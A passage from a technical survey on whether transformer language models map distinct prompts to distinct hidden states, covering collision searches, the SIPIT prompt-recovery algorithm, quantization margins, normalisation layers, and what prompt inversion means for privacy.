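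GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, also takes the same value at some pairs of points. But a GELU unit gives the inputs 1 and 2 the same output only if $(w, b)$ lies on a certain line or curve, which has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues found analytic activation functions in all 18 language models they checked. A transformer with ReLU could still separate all its prompts, since its skip connections carry the input past the inactive units, but this proof does not establish that it does.

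### Limits of the theorem

The proof also assumes that the model adds a separate learned vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. Llama, Mistral and many other current models instead use rotary embeddings, which let positions affect only the attention weights. If a prompt to such a model is one token repeated, with nothing before it, every position starts with the same vector. Any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector, so the hidden states remain identical through every block. "yes" and "yes yes" therefore have the same final state whatever the weights. Starting every prompt with a special token, as Llama models normally do, removes this counterexample.

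von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, states the result in a form that allows for such cases. For each layer, either the model fails to separate the prompts for every choice of weights, or it separates them for almost every choice. The same paper extends the training argument to other smooth optimisers, such as Adam, but not to training that clips gradients or uses low-precision updates.

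Computers also store weights with a limited number of digits, so the weight settings they can store form a finite set, which has measure zero. The theorem therefore can't rule out collisions in any particular stored model. It makes them implausible unless the architecture or the rounding favours them, and tests on real models are needed to check whether either does.

### Searching for collisions

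Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of web and other text, and Python code. They compared the last-position states of all pairs, about 5 billion, and counted a distance below $10^{-6}$ as a collision. They found no collisions in any model or layer. The table gives the smallest distance between any two prompts in four of the models.

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
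|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

In the Llama and Qwen models that von Strauss tested, the hidden states grew longer with depth, as did the distances between the closest prompts. When divided by the hidden states' average length, these distances stayed roughly constant, so their increase does not mean that later layers separate prompts better in relative terms.

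The closest pairs in Llama and Mistral were nearly identical pieces of Python code, most of which differed only by extra line breaks at the end. For a harder test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, to each. They again found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma3-1B. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model. That figure fits Gemma's vocabulary if they compared only continuations of the same prompt, but the same procedure would give about 13 billion pairs for GPT-2's smaller vocabulary.

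They also looked for collisions among prompts that lead to the same prediction. They took 10,000 random passages of 50 tokens and ended each with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The predicted next token was always "dog", so all these prompts lie in one argmax preimage. Yet the smallest distance between any two prompts' final states was 3.5 in Mistral and 6.2 in Llama.

These tests cover a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) searched for collisions in models of DNA sequences and found no identical embeddings. It notes that a finite search does not prove injectivity or show whether anyone could recover the sequences in practice.

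### Recovering a prompt token by token

If different prompts have different hidden states, it should be possible to work out the prompt from them. Trying all prompts is hopeless, but the structure of a transformer allows a shortcut, because the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Nikolaou and colleagues use this in an algorithm called SIPIT. Given the hidden states of one layer at every position, it works as follows:

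1. For the first position, try tokens from the vocabulary, run the model on each, and compare the resulting state with the observed one. Keep the token that matches.
2. For the next position, append candidate tokens to the part already recovered, and again keep the one that matches.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

Recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most 20 trials for each token in the vocabulary, or about a million for GPT-2. SIPIT usually needs far fewer because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. On 100 prompts of this length, it recovered every token, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took 3,890 seconds. An earlier gradient method, which looked for prompts that approximately reproduce the states, recovered none of the original prompts.

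SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral and Llama with 4-bit weights, after trying only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. It can handle small errors in the observed states, because the correct token is still the closest match as long as each error is less than half the distance between the states of any two candidate tokens.

The algorithm needs the state at every position. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes it as reconstructing the prompt from the last position's state alone, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. With only the last state, the search can't proceed one token at a time, because it can't confirm the first token before guessing the second. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study of recovery by gradient methods, also uses the final layer's states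 at every position. It notes that the answer is unique but hard to compute efficiently.

### Margins and quantization

Whether two states remain distinct after rounding depends on how far apart they were. Von Strauss defines the margin $m$ of a set of prompts as the smallest distance between any two of their states at a given layer. If rounding moves every state by less than $m/2$, no two can meet. This bound is the largest possible, because any larger one would allow the closest two states to meet at their midpoint.

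Quantization stores numbers with fewer bits by rounding them to evenly spaced levels. If the levels are $\delta$ apart, each coordinate moves by at most $\delta/2$, and a vector with $d$ coordinates by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Rounding therefore creates no collisions if

$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, $d$ is 4,096, so the condition requires levels less than $m/64$ apart. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the levels are whole numbers, 0.4 and 0.6 round to different values even though they are only 0.2 apart.

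von Strauss tested this on Llama and Qwen models with prompts from a pool of 100,000 film reviews and web texts. There were no collisions at full precision or with the states rounded to 8 bits per coordinate. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The spacing of the levels depended on the largest coordinate anywhere in the layer, which makes 4-bit rounding very coarse. If that coordinate were 150, the levels would be 20 apart, and every value between −10 and 10 would become zero. As von Strauss notes, a quantizer with a separate scale for each coordinate could do less damage.

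The comparison with the theoretical condition is less convincing. Von Strauss finds that the condition matches where collisions did and didn't occur, but reads $m$ from a plot of the first percentile of the distances between each prompt and its nearest neighbour. The true margin is the minimum of these distances, which may be much smaller. The 8-bit result was therefore observed only for the sampled prompts, and this comparison doesn't confirm that it is guaranteed to hold in general.

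Nikolaou and colleagues also tested quantization, but they rounded the weights instead of the activations. Rounding the activations merges all the states in the same small box. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different network, whose hidden states can still take a great many values, so it is not surprising that they found no collisions even with 4-bit weights. They report that quantization more than doubled the smallest distance in the last layer, but this is true of only four of the six cases in their table. In the other two, both with 4-bit weights, the distance rose from 1.274 to 2.281 in Llama and from 1.136 to 1.748 in Mistral. The full-precision values of 1.274 and 1.136 also differ from the ones in their main test, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

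### Collisions that must exist in long prompts

Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* that transformers operate on a finite number of bits. The number of possible hidden states is therefore finite, whereas exact arithmetic would allow infinitely many. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. Choosing one of Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens takes about 17 bits, so at about 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states, and some prompts must share a final state exactly. At 4 bits per number, this happens from about 970 tokens.

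Llama-3.1 accepts prompts of more than 100,000 tokens. When it runs at 16 bits, there are more possible prompts than possible last-position states, so some prompts must share a state. But nearly all of these prompts are random strings of tokens, so this counting argument does not show that any two ordinary texts share one. It also does not apply to the states at all positions taken together, because a longer prompt has more of them.

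Different prompts may be more likely to share a hidden state when they are long. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions, the final states of two different prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. Roughly, if attention spreads evenly over $n$ positions, changing one token changes the average by about $1/n$. With 1,000 positions, 16-bit rounding may erase that change.

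Ordinary prompts seem less prone to this. Nikolaou and colleagues found that in GPT-2 the smallest distance between states grew with prompt length and then levelled off. Von Strauss divides the distance between two states by the number of positions at which the prompts differ, and reports that this ratio declines with length. But two unrelated texts differ at nearly every position, so the ratio tends to fall as prompts get longer even if the states stay equally far apart.

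### From the final state to the logits

As noted earlier, a language model's final projection need not discard anything, because it usually has more outputs than inputs. It computes the logits as

$$\text{logits} = U\, \text{norm}(h),$$

where $h$ is the final state, norm is a normalisation layer, and $U$ has one row per token and $d$ columns. In Llama-3.1-8B, that is about 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns. If the columns are linearly independent, or in other words $U$ has full column rank, no direction is in its nullspace, and the logits determine the normalised state. Even 4,096 of the logits are enough if their rows are independent. Softmax then removes only a constant that is common to all the logits. This loses nothing about the state unless some combination of the columns of $U$ gives the same value for every token.

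Two common forms of the normalisation layer are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries and divides by $\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the entries and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, and it replaces $\sigma^2$ with the average of the squared entries. Both then multiply each entry by a learned factor, which loses no information unless a factor is zero. LayerNorm also adds a learned constant to each entry.

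What these layers discard depends on $\varepsilon$:

| Layer | Discarded if ε = 0 | Discarded if ε > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | the mean, and the length of the vector after subtracting it | the mean |
| RMSNorm | the length of the vector | nothing |

For example, LayerNorm gives (3, 1) and (13, 11) the same output, because subtracting the mean leaves (1, −1) in both cases. Subtracting the mean from (6, 2) leaves (2, −2), which is twice as long. With $\varepsilon = 0$, dividing by the standard deviation turns this into (1, −1) too. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the outputs are about (0.71, −0.71) and (0.89, −0.89), so the length before division can still be recovered from the output.

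In general, let $n$ be the output before the learned factors and $q$ the average of its squared entries. For LayerNorm, $q = \sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + \varepsilon)$, which increases with $\sigma^2$ and is always below 1. Solving for $\sigma^2$ gives

$$h - \mu = n\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1 - q}},$$

where $\mu$ is subtracted from every entry. For RMSNorm, the same formula with $\mu = 0$ recovers $h$ completely.

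In practice, the length is nearly lost as well. With a typical $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-5}$, doubling the length of a vector with a variance of 1 changes $q$ only from 0.99999 to 0.9999975, a difference that disappears at 16-bit precision. Moving in this direction barely changes the output, as with the small singular values discussed earlier.

Losing the mean would merge two prompts only if their final states differed by the same amount in every coordinate. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues extends to rule this out for almost all weights, because the logits are also analytic in the weights and the proof's hand-built examples still separate the prompts with a suitable $U$. Different prompts therefore almost surely have different logits too, in exact arithmetic. Only taking the argmax merges many prompts, as with the 10,000 that all led to "dog".

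### Injectivity and usable information

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, argues that separating a finite set of inputs is a weak property, which almost any model has because its outputs have so many dimensions. The pairs of digits at the start of this section support that view, since even a layer with a single output separates them for almost all weights. Badger distinguishes three meanings of "invertible":

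- The model is one-to-one and onto for all continuous inputs and outputs, which transformers are not.
- It gives different outputs for all the inputs in some finite set, which is almost guaranteed.
- Someone can find and run a procedure that recovers the inputs with a feasible amount of computation.

To test the third meaning, Badger froze several language models and trained a second network to reconstruct the prompt from the final state at the last position. Training was limited to about 24 hours on one H100, a fast AI chip. The table shows the percentage of tokens the second network recovered from ordinary web text.

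| Prompt length | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Qwen 3, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 34.8 | 35.7 |
| 64 tokens | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| 256 tokens | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| 512 tokens | 5.3 | 5.6 |

At 512 tokens, the decoder recovered 4.7% from a small transformer with random weights and 5.0% from the same kind of model after training to predict the next token. It recovered 43.3% from a transformer of that size trained to reproduce its input. A vector of this size can therefore hold far more recoverable information than it does after next-token training.

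These percentages are lower bounds on how much can be recovered from the states. When Badger froze the model trained to reproduce its input and trained a new decoder for it, recovery fell from 43.3% to 33.5%, although the states contained at least as much information as before. A better decoder might also recover more from Llama and Qwen. The results don't contradict the theorem, because a state can identify a prompt uniquely in a form that nobody can read. For example, if a model encoded the whole prompt in one coordinate, starting at the twentieth decimal place, its states would all be different, but a tiny error would destroy the information.

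Nikolaou and colleagues write that if a probe fails to find a property in a hidden state, the reason is not that the information is missing. That is correct in exact arithmetic, and it removes the limit that shared activations place on explanations of image classifiers. But it also means that every property of a prompt, however obscure, is some function of its final state, so we learn nothing about the model from the claim that a state "contains" a property. The informative measurements are how simple a probe can be and still find the property, and how much noise it can tolerate.

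Large preimages still exist if the inputs don't have to be text. The embeddings of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small contain 20 × 768 = 15,360 numbers, but the final state has only 768. Near a typical input, the embeddings can therefore change in at least 14,592 independent directions without changing the state to first order. Nearly all the vectors reached this way correspond to no token. Badger notes, citing earlier work, that an input optimised to match a language model's outputs need not resemble the original. SIPIT avoids this problem because it tests only real tokens.

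The distinction also affects privacy. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that companies should protect stored hidden states as they would the user's own text, and *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* treats them as a lossless copy of the input. SIPIT supports this for systems that store the hidden states at every position. The theorem shows that the text is also recoverable in principle from the last position's state alone, but Badger's decoders recovered only about a third of the tokens that way, even from 16-token prompts.
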